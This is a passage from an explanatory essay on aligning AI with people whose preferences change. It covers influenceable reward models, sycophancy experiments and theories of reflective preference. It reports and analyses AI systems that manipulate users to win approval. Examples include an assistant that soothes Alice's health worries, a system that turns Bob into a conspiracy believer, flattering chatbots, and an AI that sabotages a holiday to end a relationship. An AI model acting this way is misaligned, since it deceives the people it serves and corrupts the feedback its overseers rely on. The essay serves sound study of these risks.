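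The reasons people give could help explain why their answers changed. In the kidney-allocation study, Keswani and colleagues asked whether an AI should follow the earlier judgement, the later one, an average or something else. They thought this depended on whether the person had adopted new values or changed their judgement for an arbitrary reason. But the experiment with secretly reversed moral opinions showed that a system should not take every explanation at face value.

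A system could record the smoker's reasons at four o'clock and ask her the next morning whether she still found them convincing. It could also ask which judgement it should follow next time, but she would have to answer in one state or the other.

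## What if the AI itself changes what people endorse?

An AI that learns people's preferences and talks to them every day can change what they endorse as well as discover it. This is a problem for developers who judge a system by people's later approval, because the system can get that approval either by helping people or by changing them until they approve of whatever it did.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but feeling satisfied. Her approval is sincere, but it is poor evidence that the assistant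 served her well, because the assistant was trained to produce it.

None of the standards that Carroll and colleagues compare reliably blocks this kind of influence while allowing help that people would welcome. Experiments show that flattering chatbots affect how people judge their own conduct, but most were too short to show whether the effects last.

### People whose evaluations can change

In the usual model of reinforcement learning, a system acts in a series of steps, and one fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change as well. At step *t*, the world is in state *s*ₜ and the person is in a "cognitive state" θₜ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action *a*ₜ can affect both, so the model needs the probability of each combination of new states:

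*T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ).

*R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that someone in cognitive state θ would give to an action *a* that takes the world from *s* to *s*′. She can also score actions that would happen while she was in a different state, as when a calm smoker disapproves of smoking during a craving. The scores are those a preference-learning method would infer from her at the time, so they may reflect what she wants rather than what she endorses, but the argument applies to both.

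In one of the paper's examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy material, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook.

| Who evaluates | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy material |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original outlook | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system aims to maximise the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over *H* steps, doing nothing scores 10*H*. Showing him the material every time scores −100 at the first step, when he still objects, and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100*H* − 200. With three or more steps, the second total is higher, so the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

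Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who have two possible outlooks and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the changed person would give higher scores in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change them. A system that planned only one step ahead would leave Bob unchanged, but it would not protect a reader who enjoys clickbait today and stops trusting the site tomorrow.

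### Eight standards and their faults

The system converts Bob because his score at each moment counts equally. Carroll and colleagues compare this standard with seven others. Their results for Bob and for a second person, Derek, appear below. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI can encourage him to become a poet or leave him alone.

| Standard | Whose evaluation counts | Bob, starting as a sceptic | Derek |
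|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Encourages him until just before the end |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
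| Myopic | The person at each moment, with no planning ahead | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Privileged | The state that designers consider authoritative | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every state the person could reach | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The final standard gives a system the most freedom to influence people, though it seems attractive because people often understand a decision better afterwards. It gives no weight to Bob's original objection. Derek's case is stranger, since the system stops encouraging him just before the end, presumably so that he returns to his old ambition and looks back on his poetry with approval. Carroll and colleagues think this standard resembles the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished responses. A chatbot trained this way can do well by flattering people, sounding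 authoritative or hiding information.

A system that judges everything by a person's initial evaluations can still have reason to influence her. If Bob were already a believer when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy material and pull him back whenever he began to doubt. It would also push Derek into a life that makes him unhappy, because it would judge that life only by what he wanted at the start.

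Designers could judge an AI by the evaluations a person would have had without it. This allows for some change in her views, but not for improvements that depend on the AI. A therapy chatbot, for example, could not aim at a healthier outlook that its user would never have reached alone. A stricter rule would forbid the AI to alter her development at all, but that often leaves it with nothing useful to do. Designers could also treat her evaluations in one particular state as authoritative, but they would first have to settle the disputes about which of her selves has that authority.

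Carroll and colleagues proposed the last standard in the table themselves. It accepts a policy π only if every state the person could reach rates the expected result at least as highly as the result of inaction:

*EU*_θ(π) ≥ *EU*_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ.

Here *EU*_θ is the expected total score according to θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it cannot improve for any state without making it worse for another. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule of acting only where all states agree, except that the system does nothing when states disagree, while their rule gives no answer. Bob with his original outlook can veto the conspiracy material, but a single unreasonable state could also block something Bob would want in every other state.

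### The same numbers, a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. If it does, she becomes energetic, is glad of the nudge and wants more of them, even for times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob. Any standard that rules out converting Bob therefore also rules out nudging Diana, except the privileged standard, under which designers can choose a different state for each person.

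This shows that the scores alone cannot distinguish welcome influence from unwelcome influence, but a fuller model might. It could record that Bob came to believe false things, whereas Diana may have learned only that exercise makes her feel better. Carroll and colleagues accept that more information would help but doubt that designers could capture everything relevant about every situation.

Some influence is deliberate. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether rewording a question would bring people's stated preferences closer to the formula that a preference learner uses to interpret them. With one formula, the system learned a better reward function. With another, the results were mixed, and the new wording helped only when there was more data. Rewording a question seems harmless if it only helps people express what they already value in a form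 a machine can use, but a closer fit to the formula does not show whether the question clarified their preferences or changed them.

### Approval that the treatment produces

The hardest case arises when something makes a person blissful and content to stay that way. Suppose an implant would make a woman intensely happy for life but end her interest in her work and her friends. She refuses it, but an AI system predicts that she will be grateful later and arranges for her to have it anyway. Once she has it, she is grateful. A drug or an environment designed to please her would raise the same question. The case of the man with the brain stimulator is different because he chose his mania when he was not manic.

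Her refusal and her later approval both look like good evidence about whether the implant benefits her, but either could be mistaken. The implant had no part in her refusal, and she knew what she would be giving up. But she had never felt what it offers, and people often misjudge states they are not in. By the time she approved, she had lived both ways, but the implant might have made her approve even if it was bad for her.

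Bayes' theorem helps to show how much her approval is worth. Let *G* mean that the implant is good for her, by whatever standard is correct, and let *A* mean that she later approves of it. Her approval multiplies the odds of *G* by

*P*(*A* | *G*)/*P*(*A* | not *G*).

Suppose we start out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that the implant is good for her, and that she would approve of it with probability 0.99 if it is good for her and 0.95 if it is not. Her approval then raises our estimate only to 31 per cent. Suppose we also start at 30 per cent for piano lessons, but she would approve of them with probability 0.9 if they are good for her and 0.2 if they are not. Her approval then raises our estimate to 66 per cent.

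The same reasoning applies to her refusal. If almost everyone would refuse such an implant at first, however good it was for them, then her refusal is weak evidence that it would be bad for her. The two verdicts may seem evenly matched when both are weak evidence.

We can't dismiss people's approval of something just because that thing helped cause the approval. An alcoholic who resisted treatment and is now sober may be glad of the treatment partly because it changed her. Her approval is still some evidence that the treatment was good for her if she would have complained about one that left her miserable.

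Someone could test whether the blissful woman's approval is of this kind by asking how she feels about other events, such as losing her savings or breaking her leg. Her approval of the implant is worthless as evidence if she is just as pleased about those, but worth more if she still objects to them. A better test would be to switch the implant off, wait for any withdrawal to pass and ask her again while she still remembers life with and without it. Her reasons might help too, although the experiment with secretly reversed moral opinions showed that people can fluently defend a view they never held.

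She might then say that the bliss was wonderful but she doesn't want it back. That view would be coherent and would favour her original refusal. If she asked for the implant again, her approval would be much harder to dismiss. Neither answer would settle whether bliss is enough for a good life, but in both cases she would know the alternatives and be free of the implant's influence.

Her refusal also matters apart from its value as evidence, because it is a decision about what others may do to her body. If her later gratitude could justify overriding it, people could justify doing anything to anyone by changing the victim enough to be grateful. But once she has the implant, removing it against her will would also override a refusal. The case for switching it off briefly, so that she can choose, is stronger than the case for removing it permanently.

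### Do chatbots change people's judgements?

Flattering chatbots do affect how people judge themselves, though no chatbot has this much power over people. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree or flatter too readily "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments on it. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where most human readers thought they were in the wrong, then read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with those readers. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

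The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the sycophantic AI, on 7-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People also rated the sycophantic responses about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues reached the same conclusion about repairing conflicts in the version published in *Science* in 2026, which covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

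Judging that one acted rightly is close to endorsing what one did, so this is better evidence about endorsement than most studies of craving. But in the first experiment, the comparison group read that they were in the wrong. The two-point difference therefore combines the effects of reading agreement and reading criticism, and we can't tell how far either group moved from what they would have thought on their own. People also gave their ratings straight afterwards, so some may have changed their minds by the next day.

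Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Afterwards, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They spent about as much time with other people, so the change seems to have been in how they experienced that time.

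The difference is small, and the researchers had planned to treat this measure as exploratory. Their results also give some reason to doubt that sycophancy turns people against those they are in conflict with. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. People could still become more certain that they were right without blaming anyone else more.

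When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three chatbots unlabelled, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They chose after short conversations, before three weeks of use could have affected their social lives. Their choice shows what they wanted, but not whether they would have accepted the effect on their friendships. Before people start, researchers could describe that effect and ask whether they accept it, then ask again at the end.

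### Regret, and influence without regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to classify the conversations and find cases where the chatbot could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements with its own or take over their personal decisions. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

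Severe risks were rare: the most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. But moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. About one conversation in 2,100 showed signs that someone had actually adopted a distorted belief, and about one in 5,600 showed signs of distorted action.

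Some people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But most of those who had adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs still held them, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of them.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a higher proportion of thumbs-up than average. The proportion was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, but well below average when they seemed to have acted against their values. A system that learned from these ratings would be penalized for contributing to the regretted messages but rewarded for contributing to the distorted beliefs.

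The study can't easily detect influence that people never regret, because the researchers treated expressions of regret as a sign that someone had acted against her values. The low ratings for those conversations are also partly a result of this selection method. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether someone changed her mind a month later. Because they had no comparison group, they could not tell how many people would have reached the same beliefs or sent similar messages without Claude.

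Choosing highly rated responses does not necessarily make a chatbot more harmful. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores responses during training, on 360 artificial conversations designed to invite harmful influence. Choosing the responses it scored highest did not change the rate of such influence much. The model's developers had trained it to favour honest and harmless responses as well as helpful ones, which may have offset people's liking for agreement, but it did not reliably discourage harmful influence.

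### Limiting how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran's proposal, Constructive Alignment, builds on Carroll and colleagues' model. They think that AI systems will inevitably influence what people value, and that designers should therefore govern how people's preferences develop instead of satisfying the preferences people have at one moment. Under their proposal, an AI system tries to increase a person's estimated well-being, but only in ways that meet five constraints.

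One is the test of reflective endorsement from the person's final preference state. On its own, this test has the same weakness as Carroll and colleagues' final standard, because the AI may have shaped that state. Alice's assistant would pass it easily. The other constraints are therefore essential:

- **Inner coherence** limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
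- **Bounded influence** limits how far and how fast the system may change her preferences.
- **Epistemic integrity** forbids it to make her factual beliefs less accurate, on average, where those beliefs affect her preferences.
- **Empowerment** requires it to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

Epistemic integrity can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, though their scores could not, because conspiracy material would make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while Diana's trainer need not mislead her about anything. But it would not rule out the blissful implant, which could leave all of the woman's factual beliefs intact. The implant would also satisfy inner coherence by removing every conflict among her desires, and she would endorse it at the end, so only bounded influence and empowerment would count against it.

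Bounded influence compares a person's expected preferences under the system's policy, π, with those under some baseline policy, π₀. At time *t*, the difference is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]),

where *d* measures distance. Designers set a maximum for Δ at each step and another for its total over time.

This formula treats good and bad changes alike. Suppose the smoker's approval of smoking would stay at 6 out of 10 without help, and an AI helps her lower it by one point a week for four weeks. The weekly differences from 6 are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which together use 10 units of the total allowance. Each further week that her new view lasts uses another 4 units, even if the AI does nothing more. A brief, violent swing in her views could therefore use less of the allowance than a lasting recovery.

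The formula can also miss large changes because it compares averages. If a system were equally likely to turn a political moderate into a radical of the left or of the right, her expected position would stay in the centre and Δ would be zero. Designers could fix this by comparing the whole range of possible outcomes, but they would still need to choose a baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for problems such as addiction, where leaving someone alone may harm her more than influencing her would.

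### Reliance that a person would endorse

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 applies reflective endorsement to the narrower question of reliance on Claude. It treats a person's reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can write it for her. That may change if she has said she wants to improve her own skills.

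The test works well for code because her answer probably wouldn't depend much on when she gave it. It is harder to apply to a lonely man who talks to a chatbot every evening. The wording doesn't specify whether he should reflect before he begins, during a bad night or after a year of these conversations, or what he should know about their likely effects. He might be dismayed at first by the idea of confiding mainly in a machine, but grateful for it a year later. If the conversations have made his friends seem less understanding by comparison, as Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest they could, his gratitude comes partly from the reliance he is judging.

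Other guidance in the constitution depends less on his verdict. Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to depend on it against their real interests. If someone relies on it for emotional support, it can provide that support while showing that it cares about them having other sources. Anthropic also tells Claude to draw on what people have long understood about being a good presence in someone's life, which includes not isolating them. This guidance reduces the circularity, but it also gives his endorsement a smaller role, and common wisdom about friendship could be wrong about a man who is happiest with little company.

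A more specific test would be to ask whether he would have accepted this reliance at the start if he had known how it usually turns out, and whether he still accepts it after a few weeks without the chatbot. The first question is hypothetical, and the chatbot's influence over a year could outlast a break of a few weeks. But he would at least answer the second question while he wasn't talking to the chatbot every evening.

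## Is there a stable reflective preference to be learned?

If what a person endorses on reflection depends on the day, the wording of the question and the AI she has been talking to, she may have no single reflective preference for a preference learner to find. Researchers have proposed three possibilities: people may gradually discover preferences they had all along, construct their preferences while answering, or have a stable core of preferences and no settled view on other questions.

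The third answer fits the evidence best. Philosophers have tried to fill the gaps by asking what a person would want if she were fully informed and reasoned well, but that question may not have a single answer either. Some AI researchers have therefore proposed ways of serving people that don't depend on finding a single answer.

### Discovered, constructed, or some of each

Charles Plott, who had tried with David Grether to make preference reversals disappear, later defended what he called the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (Plott, 1996). He accepted that people make mistakes on unfamiliar tasks, but thought that with practice, feedback and enough at stake, they come to choose what they really want.

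*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) argued that people often build their preferences on the spot from whatever the question makes prominent. Slovic describes an experiment on two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When people chose between them, 67 per cent preferred the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. Only 4 per cent of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Slovic thinks people who choose look for a good reason, and saving lives is an obvious one, whereas people who supply a number weigh lives against money. He expects preferences to be constructed mainly when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, like choosing a career or an operation.

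Daniel Kahneman took a middle position in emails that appear in Sugden (2024), *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*. He recalled informally asking people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one they had already bought, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount in cash. People who were asked about the lost ticket first often said no, then changed their answer to yes after considering the lost cash. People who started with the lost cash said yes to both. On reflection, then, people tended to reach the same answers whichever question came first. But when people noticed that they had contradicted themselves on the disease problem, they were "dumbfounded", and neither wording seemed to bring out what they truly preferred. Kahneman concluded that for some questions, people have no true answer to find.

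| View | After practice and feedback | People who start from different places | Different ways of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered | Mistakes become rarer | Reach the same answer | Agree in the end |
| Constructed | Answers settle into a pattern | Settle on different answers | Go on disagreeing unless people notice the conflict |
| Core and remainder | Mistakes become rarer on core questions | Reach the same answer only on core questions | Agree in the end only on core questions |

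The third view could explain almost any result if its defenders decided which questions belong to the core after seeing the results. To test it, they have to name those questions in advance.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

The best evidence comes from experiments that give people different starting points. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy something. Those whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet over 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which product they preferred but not how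 much either was worth to them.

In another experiment, the researchers played people an unpleasant noise and asked whether they would hear it again for a sum based on their social security number. People with higher numbers then demanded more money to listen, an average of $5.76 compared with $3.55. But their number had no detectable effect on how they ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus. Practice did not remove the effect on prices. When groups of six to eight people bid against one another over nine rounds, the bids within each group grew more alike, but bids in groups that had started with a high number stayed well above bids in groups that had started with a low one.

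Later researchers have disagreed about how strong the effect is. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated one of the noise experiments and used the results to urge caution about striking first findings. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the original. Other experiments have found practically no effect when people could see that the starting number was random, for example because they had rolled dice for it. So some of the business students may have taken their digits as a hint about the price.

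*Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?* (Tufano, 2008) gives a better reason to doubt that people simply discover their preferences. In its experiment, 200 students in 32 small markets bid the payment they wanted for drinking a mixture of vinegar and a soft drink. They had all tasted it already, so they could learn nothing from other people's bids about how much they would dislike it. In each of six rounds, the middle bid set the price, and those who had bid less drank the mixture and were paid that price.

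Starting numbers had no effect here either, but the markets drifted apart anyway. In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in bids, about what chance would produce. By the sixth round they accounted for 57 per cent. Tufano suggests a simple rule that would have this result. If *b*ₜ is a person's bid in round *t* and *p*ₜ is the price, then

*b*ₜ = *b*ₜ₋₁ + θ(*p*ₜ₋₁ − *b*ₜ₋₁),

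where θ is between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.25, someone who bid £1.00 and saw a price of £0.60 will next bid £0.90. The person with the middle bid set the price, so she has no reason to move, and everyone else moves towards her. Each market therefore converges on whatever price its first round happened to produce. An observer who saw only one market would probably think that its members were discovering what the drink was worth to them.

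Even when people have preferences to discover, they may stop looking too soon. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, point out that trying something new means giving up something familiar. In their model, choices eventually become stable but need not match what the person would like best. People also become too pessimistic about things they haven't tried. Someone who wrongly expects to enjoy sailing will go once and find out, but someone who wrongly expects to hate it will never go. In the experiment *Preference discovery* (2025), people learned most but not all of their preferences among imaginary goods. Because the researchers had assigned the values of those goods, the experiment shows that people can find a preference that exists, but it doesn't show that they usually have one.

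These results suggest that people have stable rankings of fairly familiar things, but that much less of a stable preference underlies their answers about exact amounts. The results come from studies of keyboards, noises and vinegar, however, and may not apply to how people want to live. A smoker who has regretted every relapse for twenty years probably has a more settled view of smoking than of what a keyboard is worth. Nobody has run a similar test on ways of living, which people can rarely try more than once or twice.

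### What a fully informed self would want

If real reflection can stop in the wrong place, a natural remedy is to appeal to ideal reflection. In *Facts and Values* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what she would want herself to want if she had full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and reasoned without mistakes. In *Moral Realism* (also 1986), he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

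Railton asks what a fully informed version of a person would want for the actual person, because the two have different needs. A smoker who already knew everything about lung disease would not need a leaflet about it, but she would want her actual self to read one. The theory is also meant to provide a stable standard. The smoker may endorse different things in the morning and the afternoon, but there should be only one answer to what she would want for her actual self if she were fully informed.

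David Velleman (1988) questioned that promise in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, a critique of a similar theory by Richard Brandt. A person can learn the same facts from pictures or from many different verbal descriptions, and each may affect her desires differently. None is the uniquely correct way to present the facts. If so, full information does not eliminate framing effects. Someone could know everything about the disease problem and still respond differently depending on whether she pictured the survivors or the dead.

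Another difficulty is that a person seems unable to compare all her possible lives from any single vantage point. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, David Sobel (1994) argued that descriptions are not enough, because a person has to experience some lives to know what they are like. If she lived each life in turn and remembered the earlier ones, she couldn't find out what it is like to be an Amish woman who has never known any other way of life. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel sees no reason to trust her judgement just after she has regained memories of so many incompatible lives. She might even see her ordinary self as people would see themselves after severe brain damage, and think such a limited life not worth living.

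In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Connie Rosati (1995) adds that how a life strikes someone depends on her character. The traits that let one person love a quiet religious life may prevent her from seeing what another person loves about danger. Anyone who could fully appreciate both would have a very different personality from the woman she was supposed to advise, and that woman could reasonably ask why a stranger's wishes should matter to her.

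The best reply to Sobel is that most decisions don't require a survey of every possible life. The smoker has lived both with and without cigarettes, and she can compare the two without knowing what it is like to be Amish. People can also remember an outlook they no longer share, as an adult remembers how much a lost toy once mattered. This reply is weaker for decisions like having a first child or converting to a religion. In those cases, a defender of the theory could accept that differently informed versions of a person would disagree, and that neither life is better for her. This position is reasonable, but it means that only some of her preferences are stable on reflection, and that the remaining questions have no single answer.

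In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), Rosati addressed the problem of authority by proposing that what someone would want under ideal conditions matters only if she would care about it when thinking normally, in a reasonably good state. This gives the actual person a say in what counts as good reflection. Kahneman similarly told Sugden that people have preferences about when they answer a question, and that most would choose to be calm, with time to think. Sugden replied that this helps only if those preferences are steady. If the smoker trusts her calm judgement in the morning but her craving judgement at four, her answer about which one to trust will also depend on when she is asked.

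### The dispute about an inner rational agent

Economists who study people's mistakes often try to recover a person's true preferences by removing the effects of error from her choices. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) object that this method assumes an inner rational agent, which was also Sugden's objection to nudges.

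They test the assumption by imagining SuperReasoner, who has perfect memory, attention, logic and self-control but ordinary human feelings. In a cafeteria, he might want cake more when it is at the front of the counter and fruit more when the fruit is there. He knows that the position doesn't affect the taste, and his self-control hasn't failed. He feels more drawn to whichever he sees first. His preference depends on the display even though he has made no errors to correct.

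In *On the Econ Within*, the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman (2016) replied to criticism of his work by arguing that correcting preferences does not require an inner agent. An adviser can identify a particular mistake and ask what the person would have preferred without it. If a woman picked the wrong pension because she misread a table, her adviser can work out what she was trying to choose without assuming she has coherent preferences about everything.

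Hausman is right about the pension, and the depressed patients who misjudged the odds of treatment are a similar case. But the adviser can't use his answer to decide what to do about the cake. To call the effect of the display a mistake, she needs a standard that it violates, and SuperReasoner has no preference between cake and fruit that is independent of the display. Correcting identifiable mistakes can therefore recover part of what someone wants, but it may not answer every question about what they want.

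### A rule with two stable end points

A small model shows how a person can reflect carefully, reach a settled view and still owe that view to where she started. Suppose a woman is thinking about whether an ambitious career is worth its costs. Let *x* be how far she approves of it, from 0 to 1. She works through many aspects of the question, such as money, friends and health. For each one, three considerations come to mind, and each favours the career with probability *x*, because she more easily recalls reasons that fit what she already thinks. She sides with the majority of the three. The share of aspects on which she sides with the career becomes her new level of approval:

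*x*_new = *x*³ + 3*x*²(1 − *x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³.

The first term in the middle expression is the chance that all three considerations favour the career, and the second is the chance that exactly two do. Suppose she starts at 0.6 if she first considers the question after a promotion, and at 0.4 if she first considers it after a friend's funeral.

| Round of reflection | Starting after the promotion | Starting after the funeral |
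|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If her approval is at 0, 0.5 or 1, another round of reflection leaves it unchanged. Near 0.5, any small lean grows by about half in each round, so she soon moves away from the middle. Near 0 or 1, her remaining doubts shrink until they disappear. She ends up with a firm view that more reflection of this kind will not change, and reflecting for longer widens the difference between the two versions of her.

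Her starting point matters less if some of the considerations don't depend on what she already thinks. Suppose half of them come from trying the career, and 70 per cent of those favour it. Each consideration then favours the career with probability 0.5*x* + 0.35, and she ends at about 0.89 from either starting point. If only a tenth come from experience, she still ends near 0 after the funeral and near 1 after the promotion. Plott's hypothesis is therefore most plausible where people have plenty of experience and can't easily interpret it to suit themselves.

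### Spread and muddle

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), an early researcher on AI risk, allowed for such cases in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that a very powerful AI should be guided by what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. It would act only where those wishes cohered, both within each person and between people.

He used "spread" for cases where the extrapolation could come out in several ways. If there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can predict, her volition about the banana is spread. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana once she had it but would complain if she didn't get one. He also wanted to measure "distance", meaning how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wish to her as she is now.

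The woman considering a career has a spread volition but not a muddled one, since each version of her would be content with her own conclusion. Pettigrew's Cheragh has a muddled one, since she would regret her choice whether or not she wrote her novel. Yudkowsky's proposal gives the AI little reason to steer either woman toward a particular choice. This is a sensible response to indeterminacy, because the AI doesn't have to treat one end point as the real one.

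But someone still has to decide which starting points to include. If the woman has three good days for every bad one, and the AI samples her days at random, it will find that she endorses the career three times out of four. If it samples only days when she is calm, her answers may all agree. Yudkowsky gave no formula for choosing the starting points and no threshold for how much spread is too much. The starting point also affects the result when nobody chooses it deliberately. An assistant that offers to talk over her career on the evening of the promotion strongly influences what she concludes, even if every question it asks is fair.

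Yudkowsky added that the AI should extrapolate people in the way they would want. This resembles Rosati's requirement and has the same weakness, because the woman's views about how to reflect could also settle in more than one way.

### Aligning with a divided person

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar think AI researchers too often leave this difficulty for later. In *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), they represent a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a process that combines the parts' wishes into action. "What she wants" could then mean what the process produces, what the parts want, or what a better process would produce. Kulveit and Hadshar describe three ways an AI might align itself with such a person, often without its designers having chosen one.

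| What the AI aligns with | How it would treat the smoker | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome of her own process | Gives her the cigarette she asks for at four | The parts that lose, such as her concern for her health |
| Her parts, combined in a new way | Works out a bargain between her craving and her health | Her own way of deciding |
| A learned model of the whole person | Depends on how the model develops | Any assurance about which of her wishes will prevail |

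The first approach can also lead an AI to change the person. In one of their examples, someone asks an assistant to make him more productive at work, and it does so by making him care less about his friends, family and hobbies. The second approach can override what the user plainly asked for. For example, someone asks for help choosing a holiday with a partner. The AI calculates that after years of reflection the user would decide to leave the partner, so it books somewhere awful to hasten the break-up.

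Bargaining between the parts raises a further problem if they disagree about facts. Kulveit and Hadshar cite a theorem by Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. If the machine's policy can't be made better for one party without being made worse for another, each judging by its own beliefs, the machine must gradually favour whichever party predicts events best. Suppose the smoker's calm part thinks a craving has a 90 per cent chance of fading within an hour, while her craving part thinks the chance is 20 per cent. If they start with equal weight, the calm part's weight rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82 per cent, after one craving fades within an hour, and to 95 per cent after two.

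Kulveit and Hadshar find the general rule somewhat cruel, even if its result for cigarettes may seem fair, because a part of a person can be bad at forecasting and still care about something important. They think Yudkowsky's proposal addresses the right problem but is too vague to turn into a training objective, and they don't claim to have a solution. They give up the hope that designers can first work out alignment for a person with one clear set of wishes and then adapt it to real people.

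### Agreed standards for a role

Designers could avoid much of the problem by aligning AI with something other than preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences change too much with time and context to guide a general-purpose assistant. They would still let a system learn preferences for narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh every consideration on a single scale. For other uses, they think an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards.

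People already treat many human roles this way. A pharmacist refuses to sell a customer a dangerous dose without first trying to discover her true self. A standard for AI assistants might require them to honour a user's request to withhold cigarettes for a day, tell her plainly that they are doing so, and let her cancel the arrangement the next morning. People could agree on that rule without agreeing on whether her morning or afternoon view is the real one.

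The proposal gives up the aim of doing whatever a particular person would most endorse. A rule that suits most smokers may be wrong for one who has thought carefully about her smoking and wants her cigarette at four. Her endorsement still counts, but only as far as the standard allows. The people who write the standard also have to decide when an assistant should defer to a user and when it should hold her to an earlier request, so they can't entirely avoid the disputes about authority.

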